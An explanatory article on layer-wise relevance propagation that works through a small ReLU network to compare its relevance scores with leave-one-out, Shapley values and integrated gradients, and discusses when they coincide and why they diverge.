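# When layer-wise relevance propagation reflects the true contributions of inputs

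## How relevance propagation works and what its scores are compared with

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. It takes one output, such as the score for the class "rooster" given a photograph, and divides it among the neurons one layer down, then among the neurons below those, until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. Displaying the relevances as colours over the photograph produces a heatmap, which people generally read as showing how much each pixel contributed to the score.

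*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for two kinds of image classifier: neural networks and the older "bag of words" models, which tally recurring visual patterns. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview by Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin research institute that helped develop the method, lists later versions for recurrent networks, support vector machines and clustering. LRP is still in use, for example in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), where it is the main method for explaining large models of single-cell data.

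Whether the usual reading of the heatmap is right depends first on what "contributed" means. The word has several exact definitions, which can give different numbers for the same network and input.

### The network and the quantity to explain

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers of neurons through which values move in one direction, from input to output. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. Much of the theory of LRP concerns networks whose nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

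aₖ = ReLU(Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ), with ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection from j to k, and bₖ is the bias of k. For the first layer, the aⱼ are the inputs. A classifier has one output neuron per class, and each explanation is for the score of one class.

The following network is small enough to work through by hand, and it will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons, no biases, and an output that adds the hidden neurons together:

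h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

At the input x = (2, 1), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 3 and y is 4. As long as neither input is negative, the network simplifies to y = x₁ + max(x₁, x₂), so x₂ affects the output only when it exceeds x₁. At (2, 1) it does not, and small changes to x₂ leave y at 4. But if x₁ were zero, x₂ alone would still produce an output of 1. Most of the disagreement described below is about whether x₂ should get credit for that.

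An attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the chosen output, which is different from how sensitive the output is to that input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts total capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The output is far more sensitive to the second investment, but investing 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second yields 1,050 from the first and only 100 from the second. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) shows the same difference in a photograph of a scooter. LRP marked the scooter, while a sensitivity map marked the empty street, because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the "scooter" score.

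### The backward pass

LRP begins with an ordinary run of the network, which fixes all the activations. The relevance of the output neuron under study is then set equal to its value, and the relevance of every other output neuron is zero. From there the procedure moves down one layer at a time. At each neuron k, a formula called a propagation rule divides the relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed k. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides it in proportion to aⱼwⱼₖ, the amount that neuron j added to k's total during the forward run:

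Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) · Rₖ

The fraction is j's share of k's total. Since j may feed several neurons, the outer sum adds up the relevance it receives from all of them. If k has a bias, the bias is also a term in the denominator. Other rules change the fraction, for example by stabilising a small denominator or favouring positive terms.

Since the fractions at each neuron add up to one, no relevance appears or disappears on the way down:

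f(x) = … = Σₖ Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ

Here f(x) is the output being explained, and the last sum runs over the inputs. This property is called conservation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, because the relevance that flows into a neuron from above flows out to the neurons below.

In the example, the output starts with relevance 4. Its total was 1 from h₁ plus 3 from h₂, so h₁ receives a quarter of the relevance, which is 1, and h₂ receives the other 3. The total of h₁ was 2 from x₁ plus −1 from x₂, which add up to 1. The shares are therefore 2/1 and −1/1, and h₁ passes 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The total of h₂ was 2 from x₁ plus 1 from x₂, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 and 1. The LRP-0 scores are the sums of what each input receives, which are 2 + 2 = 4 for x₁ and −1 + 1 = 0 for x₂.

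Two features of this small calculation recur in large networks. First, a neuron can pass one input more relevance than the neuron itself holds, provided that another input receives a negative amount to balance it. Bach and colleagues point out that the sign of the relevance flips whenever an input's contribution to a neuron has the opposite sign to the neuron's total. Second, an input can score zero even when it receives relevance from several neurons. Here, x₂ is connected to both hidden neurons and scores zero only because the two messages cancel.

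Biases complicate conservation because they absorb some of the relevance. Bach and colleagues show that a neuron with bias b and total z passes on only the fraction 1 − b/z of its relevance. If h₂ had a bias of 1, its total would be 4 and a quarter of its relevance would not reach the inputs. One can spread that quarter over the inputs afterwards, but the forward run does not determine whether or how to do so.

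### Three definitions of a contribution

Measuring what an input contributed requires knowing what the output would have been without it. An input can't be left out of a network directly, because every input neuron must hold some number. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note that people assign blame by imagining the cause absent. They model absence with a baseline, a second input that stands for "nothing there". They recommend a baseline at which the network's output is close to zero, and for images they suggest a black picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists other common choices, including the average of the data, a randomly drawn training example and a blurred copy of the image. For the example network, the baseline will be (0, 0), where the output is 0.

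The simplest definition is the leave-one-out score, which is how far the output falls when one input is set to its baseline and the others are kept. Without x₁, the example network computes f(0, 1) = 1, a fall of 3. Without x₂, it computes f(2, 0) = 4, which is no change, so the leave-one-out scores are (3, 0). *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition as its reference for true contribution, partly because the score depends only on the function the network computes, not on how the layers are arranged. However, the score can miss the contributions of redundant inputs. If the output is the larger of two equal inputs, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the output came from them.

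The Shapley value deals with redundancy by looking at all the orders in which inputs could arrive. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Begin at the baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one by one, and credit each with the change it causes on arrival. Then average over all orders. The example has two. If x₁ arrives first, the output goes from 0 to 4, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ arrives first, the output goes from 0 to 1, and x₁ then adds 3. So x₁ gets the average of 4 and 3, x₂ gets the average of 0 and 1, and the Shapley values are (3.5, 0.5). For n inputs the general formula is

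φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( f(S and i) − f(S) )

where S runs over all sets of inputs that do not contain i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the output with the inputs in S at their actual values and the rest at the baseline.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves all the inputs together. It follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the derivative of the output with respect to each input along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the input has travelled:

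IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Averaging the derivative matters where a function levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its derivative is zero, which would suggest that x had no influence. The average derivative between 0 and 2 is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives the full rise of 1. In the running example, the line consists of the points (2t, t). Both hidden neurons are active along the whole line, so the derivatives stay at 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and integrated gradients gives (4, 0).

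| Score at x = (2, 1), baseline (0, 0) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 0 | 4 |

LRP-0 therefore reproduces integrated gradients exactly, agrees with leave-one-out only on x₂, and differs from the Shapley value on both inputs. The three definitions measure different things, so matching integrated gradients does not by itself make LRP-0 correct. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one input while the other stays. The Shapley value also counts the effect x₂ would have without x₁. Integrated gradients measures the effect of each input as all inputs are scaled up together. x₂ never overtakes x₁ along that path, so it gets no credit for the effect it would have if x₁ were absent.

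Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between integrated gradients and the Shapley value is "somewhat subjective", using the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) as an example. Integrated gradients gives the whole output to x₁, the smaller input that sets the limit, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Leave-one-out gives each input 1, for a total of twice the output. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its class to satisfy certain reasonable axioms, which would have been a reason to prefer it. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer new characterizations with different sets of axioms. These characterizations show which axioms lead to integrated gradients,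 but a reader who doesn't accept the axioms need not accept the method.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes several versions of the Shapley value, which differ mainly in how they treat absent inputs. The version above uses a fixed baseline. A popular alternative averages the output over all the data points that match the inputs known so far, and it can credit inputs that the model never uses. In one of the paper's examples, the output is y², the point to explain is x = 5, y = 5, and no other data point has either value. Learning x is then enough to identify the point, so x and y each receive 11.25, although x does not appear in the function. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that they trained on records of 442 diabetes patients. The trained model did not use seven of its ten variables, yet the data-averaging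 version gave those seven non-zero scores, while the fixed-baseline version gave them zero. The fixed baseline is the more natural comparison for LRP, which uses only the network and one input, not the rest of the data.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of definition. Suppose the baseline for the example is (1, 1), perhaps because that is the average input. The output there is 2. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and integrated gradients then give (2, 0), because raising x₁ from 1 to 2 raised the output from 2 to 4, while x₂ stayed at 1. LRP-0 still gives (4, 0), because its formula doesn't include a baseline. Bach and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since the method needs no second point besides the input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) instead classes LRP among the methods with an implicit baseline. That description fits LRP-0 well, because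 LRP-0 assigns relevance in proportion to activation times weight. An input at zero therefore always receives zero relevance, so zero in effect means "absent". This causes few problems where zero is a natural absence, as with a missing word or a black pixel on a black background, but zero is an arbitrary baseline for a temperature in degrees Celsius.

None of these choices matters for a linear model without a constant, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with a zero baseline. Removing input i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, and adding it raises the output by the same amount, whatever order the inputs are added in. The derivative is wᵢ everywhere, so integrated gradients also gives wᵢxᵢ. LRP-0 assigns input i the fraction wᵢxᵢ/f(x) of the output f(x), which is again wᵢxᵢ. The scores begin to differ with the first ReLU that switches off somewhere between the baseline and the input. In the example, that ReLU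 is h₁, which is active at (2, 1) but inactive at (0, 1), where both leave-one-out and the Shapley value evaluate the model.

LRP would save a lot of computation if its relevance scores could stand in for one of the slower quantities they are compared with. LRP takes one forward and one backward run of the network, while leave-one-out takes one run per input. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations. The exact Shapley value involves every possible set of inputs, which is infeasible for an image of 10,000 pixels. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues measured 204 LRP explanations per second on VGG-16, an image network from 2014, against 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion, a form of leave-one-out that covers patches of the image instead of single pixels.

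### Why conservation is not enough

Descriptions of LRP often begin with conservation, the property that the relevances add up to the output. *HiLRP* (2026), which adapts LRP to image transformers, presents the conservation equation as the fundamental difference between a relevance map and a saliency heuristic. Conservation doesn't show that the scores are correct, but it does give them a unit. If the output is 4, a relevance of 3 can be read as three quarters of the output.

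Conservation does not determine how much relevance each input receives. In the example network, the scores (4, 0), (0, 4), (2, 2) and (1000, −996) all satisfy it because each pair sums to 4. One of the established LRP rules passes relevance through positive terms only and gives (3, 1), which also sums to 4. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, conservation at the input is a single equation in 50,176 unknowns.

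In the paper that introduced the method, Bach and colleagues wrote that conservation, meaning that the scores add up to the output, does not make a decomposition unique or guarantee that it is meaningful. Their counterexample divides the output of a linear model among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ at (2, 1), the terms are 6 and −1 and the output is 5, so x₁ gets about 4.29 and x₂ about 0.71. These scores add up to 5, but x₂ gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. In general, this rule gives every input's score the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against it.

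They treated LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms could satisfy, and suggested further constraints to narrow the choice. One requires that, at a neuron whose total and relevance are both positive, an input with a larger positive term receive no less relevance than an input with a smaller one. This rules out implausible divisions of relevance but, as they acknowledge, does not determine the exact values. A more recent proposal, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026), keeps conservation as a constraint and selects, from the flows of relevance that satisfy it, the one closest in relative entropy to a reference flow derived from the forward run. This gives a single answer for a given reference, but different references yield the different LRP rules, so someone still has to choose the reference.

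The leave-one-out scores in the example add up to 3, but the output is 4. Scores that conserve must add up to the output, so no conserving method can match leave-one-out at this input. In general, conservation conflicts with the goal of approximating leave-one-out. It does not conflict with Shapley values or integrated gradients when the output at the baseline is zero, because both add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In that case, conservation is necessary for scores to match either definition, but not sufficient.

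### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of these definitions refer to the network, but people who look at a heatmap usually judge whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. A heatmap is faithful if it agrees with the network under a stated definition of contribution, and plausible if it agrees with a human viewer's expectations. It can have either property without the other. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter by Samek, Arras and colleagues, several of whom developed LRP, describes a competition-winning model that recognized pictures of horses by a copyright tag. A faithful heatmap for that model marks the tag, though this looks like a mistake, and a heatmap that neatly outlined the horse would be plausible but wrong.

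Checking heatmaps against boxes that people have drawn around objects is a weak test, because an object's surroundings may also have influenced the network, and the test would penalize a method for reporting that. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also marked part of the leaf the butterfly was sitting on. Some of the original evidence for LRP was visual. Bach and colleagues trained a classifier to detect polygons among circles and found positive relevance near the polygons, weakly negative relevance near the circles and almost none elsewhere. We would expect this pattern from a classifier that detects polygons, so it supports the signs and rough locations of the scores, but it is much weaker evidence for their sizes.

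How easy a heatmap is to read is separate from how closely it matches the network's computation. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues used a heatmap's file size as a rough measure of how much a person has to take in. For VGG-16, the average was about 700 bytes for occlusion, 1,800 for LRP and 5,800 for integrated gradients. By that measure, LRP is much easier to read than integrated gradients, but integrated gradients still found pixels that mattered a great deal to the network. The same review reports that deleting the tenth of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest removed most of the network's score for a picture of a dog, even though the picture looked almost intact to a viewer.

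Samek and colleagues add that "ground truth" explanations are generally impossible to collect, because an expert would first have to understand how the network decides. This is true of large networks if the goal is the single correct explanation. It is less of an obstacle once someone has chosen a definition of contribution and a baseline, because contributions can then be calculated, exactly for small networks and with more computation for larger ones.

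Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which attribution method is correct is usually ill-posed, since the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their argument seems to fit disputes in which nobody has said what the scores are meant to measure, but it does not imply that all sets of scores are equally good. Whether LRP-0 equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline on a given network has a definite answer, and in the example at (2, 1) they are equal.

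LRP is a family of rules, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* stresses that the choice of rule for each layer needs to be justified. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* uses a faithfulness test to choose the combination of rules separately for each architecture, which suggests that no one combination was best for all of them. Whether the relevances match what the inputs contributed therefore depends on the definition of contribution, the network and the propagation rules.

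## Networks for which the scores are exact

There is a reason that LRP-0 and integrated gradients both gave (4, 0) in the running example. In networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, LRP-0 reduces to a simpler formula, gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. We can use this formula to work out when LRP-0 matches integrated gradients, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values.

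### LRP-0 is gradient × input in ReLU networks

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, and Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, each published a proof, and Ancona and colleagues later derived the equality from a more general result. The claim is that every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation:

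Rₖ = aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ

This holds at the output neuron, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it also holds for every neuron k in some layer. LRP-0 then gives neuron j, one layer down, the relevance

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ / zₖ) · ∂f/∂aₖ

where zₖ is k's total, including its bias. For a ReLU, aₖ/zₖ is 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative, and the derivative of the ReLU takes the same two values. The last sum is therefore what the chain rule gives for ∂f/∂aⱼ, so Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. Repeating the step down to the inputs gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

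Max-pooling passes on only the largest of a group of activations, so its derivative is 1 for that activation and 0 for the others. The proof therefore covers max-pooling if the largest activation receives all the relevance. If a total is exactly zero, the fraction is undefined, so an implementation needs a small constant in the denominator. Shrikumar and colleagues prove the equality in the limit as that constant goes to zero.

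In the example at (2, 1), the derivatives are 2 and 0, and multiplying them by the inputs gives (4, 0).

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a ReLU network in effect generates a separate linear function for each data point, and that LRP-0 gives the terms of that function. Inputs that activate the same neurons share one function and are together called a linear region. For positive inputs, the example has two regions, one where x₁ is larger and y = 2x₁, and one where x₂ is larger and y = x₁ + x₂.

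Even an exact score can be misread when the data contain noise. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus some interference, x₂ is the interference alone, and the model computes x₁ − x₂ to recover the signal. LRP-0 gives x₂ a non-zero score. This is correct about the model, which does subtract x₂, but it does not mean that x₂ carries information about the signal.

### Activations other than the ReLU

For a general activation function φ, Ancona and colleagues show that LRP multiplies the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio φ(z)/z replaces the derivative φ′(z) at every neuron, where z is the neuron's total input. The ratio and the derivative are equal for every z only if φ is a straight line through the origin on each side of zero. The leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative totals instead of setting them to zero, meets this condition. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein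 Distance Minimization* (2021) accordingly notes that its version of LRP for a leaky-ReLU network reduces to gradient × input when the parameter gamma is zero. A ReLU capped at 6 does not meet the condition, because at z = 8 the ratio is 0.75 and the derivative is 0.

The GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU that is common in transformers, does not meet this condition either. Its formula is GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The ratio GELU(z)/z is therefore Φ(z), while the derivative is Φ(z) plus z times the standard normal density.

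| Total z | Ratio used by LRP-0 | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 1.012 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| −1 | 0.159 | −0.083 |

For large positive totals, the difference hardly matters. Below about −0.75, the derivative is negative and the ratio is positive, so the two methods pass on values with opposite signs.

LRP-0 can still be the more accurate of the two. For a single GELU with input −1 and output −0.159, gradient × input gives +0.083, while LRP-0 gives −0.159, which is exactly the change in output from its value at zero. Because the GELU is zero at zero, φ(z)/z is its average slope between 0 and z, and integrated gradients uses the same average.

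With several layers, layer-wise relevance propagation may no longer match integrated gradients, because averaging each neuron's slope separately does not give the average slope of the whole network. Ancona and colleagues prove that it instead gives the same scores as DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a baseline run of the network, if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and its activation functions are zero at zero. In their tests, DeepLIFT was usually close to integrated gradients, except in recurrent networks that multiply activations together.

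LRP-0 can give badly wrong scores when the activation function is not zero at zero. For example, the sigmoid, which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1, outputs about 0.5 at a total of 0.01. The ratio of output to total is then about 50, although the slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance concentrated on a few inputs in networks of sigmoid or softplus units, and they suspect that such ratios are the cause.

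### When the scores equal a contribution

Gradient × input describes the linear function that applies around x. All three definitions of a contribution also use inputs away from x, with one or more coordinates smaller or zero. LRP-0 matches a definition if the same linear function applies at the inputs that definition uses.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline uses only the inputs on the line from zero to x. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every total in the first layer by t. ReLUs and max-pooling preserve this factor, so it reaches every later layer and the output:

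f(tx) = t · f(x) for t > 0

No neuron's total changes sign along the line, so the same neurons stay active and the gradient stays constant. The average gradient along the line is therefore the gradient at x, so LRP-0 equals integrated gradients at every input and needs only one backward pass. In a network with biases, the two are still equal at any x for which the whole line stays in one linear region.

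For the scores to also match leave-one-out, the output must follow the same linear function after one input is set to zero. It does if the masked input is in the same linear region as x or on that region's boundary. At (2, 1) in the example, removing x₂ leads to (2, 0), which is in the same region, and the two methods agree on x₂. Removing x₁ leads to (0, 1), across the boundary x₁ = x₂. The function 2x₁ would be 0 there, but the network's output is 1, so the leave-one-out score for x₁ is 3, while LRP-0 gives 4.

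The Shapley value uses every combination of present and absent inputs, so the condition for LRP to match it is stricter still. For the single neuron f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) at (1, 1, 1), LRP-0, integrated gradients and leave-one-out all give (1, 1, −1). But adding x₃ alone to the baseline makes the total −1, which the ReLU maps to 0, so the output doesn't change and the Shapley values are (5/6, 5/6, −2/3).

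| LRP-0 equals | Sufficient condition in a ReLU network | Example at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Biases count in the denominators | Met |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | The line from zero to x stays in one linear region (always true without biases) | Met |
| Leave-one-out | Each input with one coordinate at zero stays in the region of x | Not met at (0, 1) |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | Every input with any set of coordinates at zero stays in the region of x | Not met at (0, 1) |

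The scores can also coincide by accident when a condition fails. The conditions for leave-one-out and the Shapley value are hard for an image classifier to meet, because an image with many pixels blacked out is unlikely to activate the same neurons as the original. Simple models are more likely to meet them. Ancona et al. trained a very shallow network to classify film reviews, and all the methods they compared gave the same scores because each word contributed almost independently of the others. You et al. treat LRP as a natural approximation to leave-one-out because the two match exactly in purely linear models, but a single ReLU switching off is enough to break the match, as h₁ does at (0, 1).

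### Biases and saturation

Within a linear region, a ReLU network with biases computes

f(x) = g₁x₁ + … + gₙxₙ + β

where β is the combined effect of all the biases. LRP-0 gives input i the term gᵢxᵢ, so the biases absorb exactly β.

Leaving part of the output with the bias can be correct. The neuron f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) outputs 4 at (2, 1), and LRP-0 gives the inputs 2 and 1 and leaves 1 with the bias. The output at (0, 0) is also 1, so the inputs raised it by 3, and all three definitions of a contribution give (2, 1). If we drop the bias from the denominator, the inputs share the full 4 in the ratio 2 to 1, or about 2.67 and 1.33. These scores add up to the output but match none of the definitions. The proof by Kindermans and colleagues keeps the bias share separate by treating each bias as an additional input neuron.

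The equality with gradient × input requires an implementation to count the bias once in the denominator, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) does. Ancona and colleagues print the formula with the bias inside the sum over inputs, which, read literally, counts it once per input. That would contradict the equality they prove, so it is presumably a notation error.

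Another option is to train the network with biases constrained to be zero or negative, as *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) recommends. The constraint is meant to fit deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that derives LRP rules by expanding each neuron's relevance around a reference point. For LRP-0, zero biases guarantee equality with integrated gradients, but a negative bias can inflate the scores. For example, if f = ReLU(x − 10), the output at x = 10.1 is 0.1, but LRP-0 gives x a relevance of 10.1 and the bias −10. At x = 9.9 the relevance of x is 0, so the score jumps as x passes 10. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out both give x a score of 0.1 at x = 10.1 and have no such jump.

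Biases can also make LRP-0 miss the inputs' contribution entirely. The function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is 0 at (0, 0), rises to 1 when x₁ + x₂ = 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums. At (1, 1) the hidden neuron is inactive, so the whole output comes from the output neuron's bias, and LRP-0 gives (0, 0). Leave-one-out also gives (0, 0), because either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1. But removing both inputs lowers the output to 0. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the inputs, and the first input added gets all the credit each time, so it gives (0.5, 0.5). Integrated gradients gives the same result. The agreement between LRP-0 and leave-one-out therefore doesn't show that their scores are right here, since both miss the contribution that the two inputs make together.

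In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out that gradient × input fails on saturated functions of this kind, and that integrated gradients handles them with more computation. They propose DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass. Between the baseline and (1, 1), the hidden neuron's total falls from 1 to −1 and its activation falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT divides the change in activation by the change in total to get a slope of ½, where LRP-0 uses 0, so the inputs receive (0.5, 0.5).

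### Why the gradients of deep networks are noisy

LRP-0 computes a well-defined quantity, but practitioners often use other rules, mainly because the gradient in a deep network can change abruptly while the output barely changes.

A small construction shows how depth causes this. The function

T(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding the output into the same function again produces two peaks with slopes twice as steep, and each further layer doubles both the number of peaks and the slopes. After ten layers the output still lies between 0 and 1, but it consists of 1,024 straight pieces with slopes of +1,024 and −1,024. Near x = 0.7, gradient × input is about 717 in size, and moving x by a thousandth can flip its sign. The biases absorb the difference between such a score and an output of at most 1.

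The same mechanism operates in trained networks, though they are not built to be this extreme. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. In a ReLU network, each path adds the product of its weights if all its neurons are active. When one neuron switches off, every path through it drops out of the sum. Since many paths have opposite signs and largely cancel, switching a few neurons can reverse the sign of the derivative. Neighbouring pixels also reach the output through different weights, so their derivatives can differ sharply even where the image is smooth.

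Ancona and colleagues compared gradient-based methods, including LRP, with occlusion on Inception V3, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. The gradient-based methods all produced heatmaps that varied more from pixel to pixel than occlusion's did, and the signs of their scores were poor predictors of the effect of removing pixels.

The noisy scores are still exact for the linear region around x, but that region may be too small to contain any of the inputs a reader has in mind when asking what a pixel contributed. Other LRP rules reduce the noise but lose the equality with the gradient. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) attributes the epsilon rule's cleaner heatmaps partly to the rule absorbing relevance that would otherwise go to weakly activated neurons. It also reports that methods that train a classifier to keep relevance off the image background worked better with this rule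 than with LRP-0 or gradient × input. This is evidence that the epsilon rule gives a more useful training signal, but it does not show that the rule's scores are closer to the true contributions.

### Interactions leave no unique share

Some errors occur whichever rule is used. If the output is the product x₁x₂, removing either input reduces it to zero, and the function does not determine how to divide the credit between them. Transformers contain such products in their attention layers, and inputs can interact in ReLU networks too. In the example, the leave-one-out scores are 3 and 0, but removing both inputs lowers the output by 4.

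Ancona and colleagues turn this into a general test, which they call sensitivity-n. Scores pass it if, for every group of n inputs, the scores in the group add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. They prove that the methods they compare, including LRP, can pass it for every n only if the model behaves linearly. The argument extends to any method that gives each input one number. If the scores correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group, the output on the masked inputs must be a constant plus one separate term per input, with no interactions between inputs.

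*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) classifies the epsilon rule in ReLU networks as a method that omits interaction terms. A linear region has no such terms. In the example, x₁ and x₂ interact only through the bend at x₁ = x₂, which the gradient at (2, 1) does not capture.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measures how large the resulting errors must be. One of its cases is the product of d inputs, all equal to 1. Removing any non-empty group of inputs lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores in each such group should add up to 1. The paper uses linear programming to find the scores with the smallest total error over all groups, and conjectures from the results for 2 to 20 inputs that this minimum grows exponentially with d.

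One can confirm the conjecture directly in this case. When d is even, giving each input a score of 2/d is optimal, and the total error is the number of ways to choose half of the inputs, minus one. That is 1 for two inputs, 5 for four and 184,755 for twenty. The number of groups grows faster than the total error. With twenty inputs there are about a million groups, so the average error is about 0.18.

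Those scores add up to 2, though, twice the output. Scores that conserve relevance must add up to 1, so if one group holds a share s, the remaining inputs hold 1 − s. Removing either set lowers the output by 1, so the errors in the two sets' scores add up to at least 1. Any conserving method, including every LRP rule that conserves relevance, is therefore wrong by about half the output on average when d is large.

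You, Qu and colleagues also test the reverse procedure, which starts with all inputs at zero and inserts groups of them. For a single product, scores of zero are wrong for only one group, because the output stays at zero until the last input is inserted. For the sum of two products that share some of their inputs, they prove a lower bound on the error, and this bound also appears to grow exponentially. The difficulty comes from multiplication in the function and would remain if the inputs were statistically independent, although they describe the inputs as correlated. Giving one score to each group of inputs that are multiplied together removes the error, and a polynomial with m terms needs at most m such groups.

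Correlation between inputs causes a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. The proof relies on there being similarly good models that use the inputs differently. The result matters to someone who wants to learn about the data from one trained network, but it does not prevent a method from describing that network correctly.

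### An impossibility theorem and its premises

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether attribution scores can answer a practical question, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of a loan. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output at x minus the output at the baseline (or its average over several baselines).
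- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem shows that, for any such method and a sufficiently rich class of models, no test based on the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. If a test is right at least 80% of the time for every model whose output is rising, then it is right at most 20% of the time for some models whose output is falling.

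An example with one input shows the idea behind the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 2, and take two functions that both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. At the input, one function is still rising, while the other has already risen above 1 and is falling. Completeness gives both a score of 1, so the score doesn't show whether a function is rising or falling at the input. The full proof uses linearity to extend this construction to many inputs.

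The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a method could still do well on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were also close to random guessing on images.

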